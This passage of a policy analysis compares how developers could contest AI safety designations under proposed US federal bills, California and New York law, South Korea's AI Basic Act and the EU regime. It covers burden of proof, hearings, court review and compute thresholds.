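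*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) promises "strong government oversight and due process" and limits the emergency power to "serious and immediate danger". It doesn't explain what hearing a developer would get or who would bear the burden of proof. The government would have a stronger record in court if its own evaluators ran the tests, so a developer should submit its objections to a test while the evaluators are still running it.

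| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What leads to a restriction | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Lack of approval before release | Failure to meet federal standards, or unacceptable danger |
| Who tests | Licensed private organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Burden of proof | The Secretary, with "adequate evidence" | Probably the developer, as applicant | Not described in the announcement |
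| Hearing | Decision within 30 days of the application | General licensing law, unless the bill provides otherwise | "Due process" promised, without details |
| Appeal or court review | Federal court in Washington, then the appeals court there | General administrative law, unless the bill provides otherwise | General administrative law, unless the final text provides otherwise |

### California and New York

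California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act identify frontier models by training compute, and neither lets a state official designate a model because of its capabilities. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy research group, notes that the laws add a revenue test only for large frontier developers. A dispute over coverage would therefore concern compute records and company accounts rather than benchmark scores. California does require large developers to explain how they assess whether their models have dangerous capabilities, but the developers set the thresholds themselves.

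### Asking the South Korean ministry for confirmation

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its "high-impact" class covers AI systems that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or fundamental rights and are used in a listed field, such as healthcare, energy, transport, drinking water, hiring or loan decisions. The class has little in common with the EU's similarly named "high-impact capabilities". A model that screens job applicants may be in the Korean class even if it is much weaker than a leading model that writes advertising copy, which is outside it.

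Article 33 requires a company to check in advance whether its system is high-impact. If the company is unsure, it can ask the Minister of Science and ICT to confirm whether it is, and the minister can consult a committee of experts. The enforcement decree gives the ministry 30 days to reply, which it can extend once by up to 30 days. The decree also appears to let a company that disagrees with the result request a second confirmation, although it would need to check the current text for the deadline before relying on this.

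Suppose a company in Seoul applies to the ministry on 1 March 2027 about a system that ranks job applicants. It should get an answer by 31 March, or by 30 April if the ministry needs more time. The ministry would consider what the system decides, how seriously a mistake could affect an applicant and whether a recruiter makes the real decision, so proving that the underlying model scores badly at mathematics would do little to help the company. The company might win by showing that recruiters read every application and often depart from the ranking.

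If the ministry confirms that the system is high-impact, the company must manage the system's risks, be able to explain its results, protect users, provide human oversight and keep records. The Act caps administrative fines at 30 million won, roughly $20,000, so a large company may care more about its reputation and customers than about the penalty.

Court review is less certain, because a company can sue only over an act that affects its legal position. The ministry could argue that its answer only describes duties that the Act already imposes. The company has the better argument, since a confirmation settles in practice which duties the ministry will enforce. If a court agreed, the company would normally have to seek revocation within 90 days of learning of the decision, and the ministry would generally have to prove that the decision was lawful. The decision would stay in effect during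 the suit unless the court suspended it to prevent harm that would be hard to repair.

South Korea has a category closer to the EU's systemic-risk class. Article 32 imposes safety duties on systems trained with very large amounts of compute, and the decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and adds further criteria. The confirmation procedure in Article 33 doesn't cover this category, so a developer that disputed its inclusion would have to raise the matter informally with the ministry or contest an order to comply. It would then face the familiar arguments about compute and test results.

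### The three systems compared

The July FRONTIER Act has its own column because it would change the American position considerably if Congress passed it.

| | European Union | United States, general law | United States, FRONTIER Act (July text, not law) | South Korea, high-impact confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burden | On the provider above the compute threshold, and on the Commission for Annex XIII designations | In court, on the company challenging the decision | On the Secretary at the hearing, and on the developer in court | The company assesses its system first; in court, generally on the ministry |
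| Hearing | Right to comment before the decision, usually in writing | Depends on the statute behind the decision | Before a provisional order unless too urgent, then an expedited hearing on request | Written request, possible expert committee, and apparently a second confirmation |
| Court review | General Court, with limited review of technical findings | Federal court, deferential on science but not on legal meaning | One court in Washington, and only after a final order | Action for revocation, if the confirmation counts as a reviewable decision |
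| Effect during dispute | Duties continue, and suspension is rare | The decision stays in force unless a court suspends it | The order stays in force, and the court can suspend it only after finding it unlawful | The decision stays in force unless a court suspends it |
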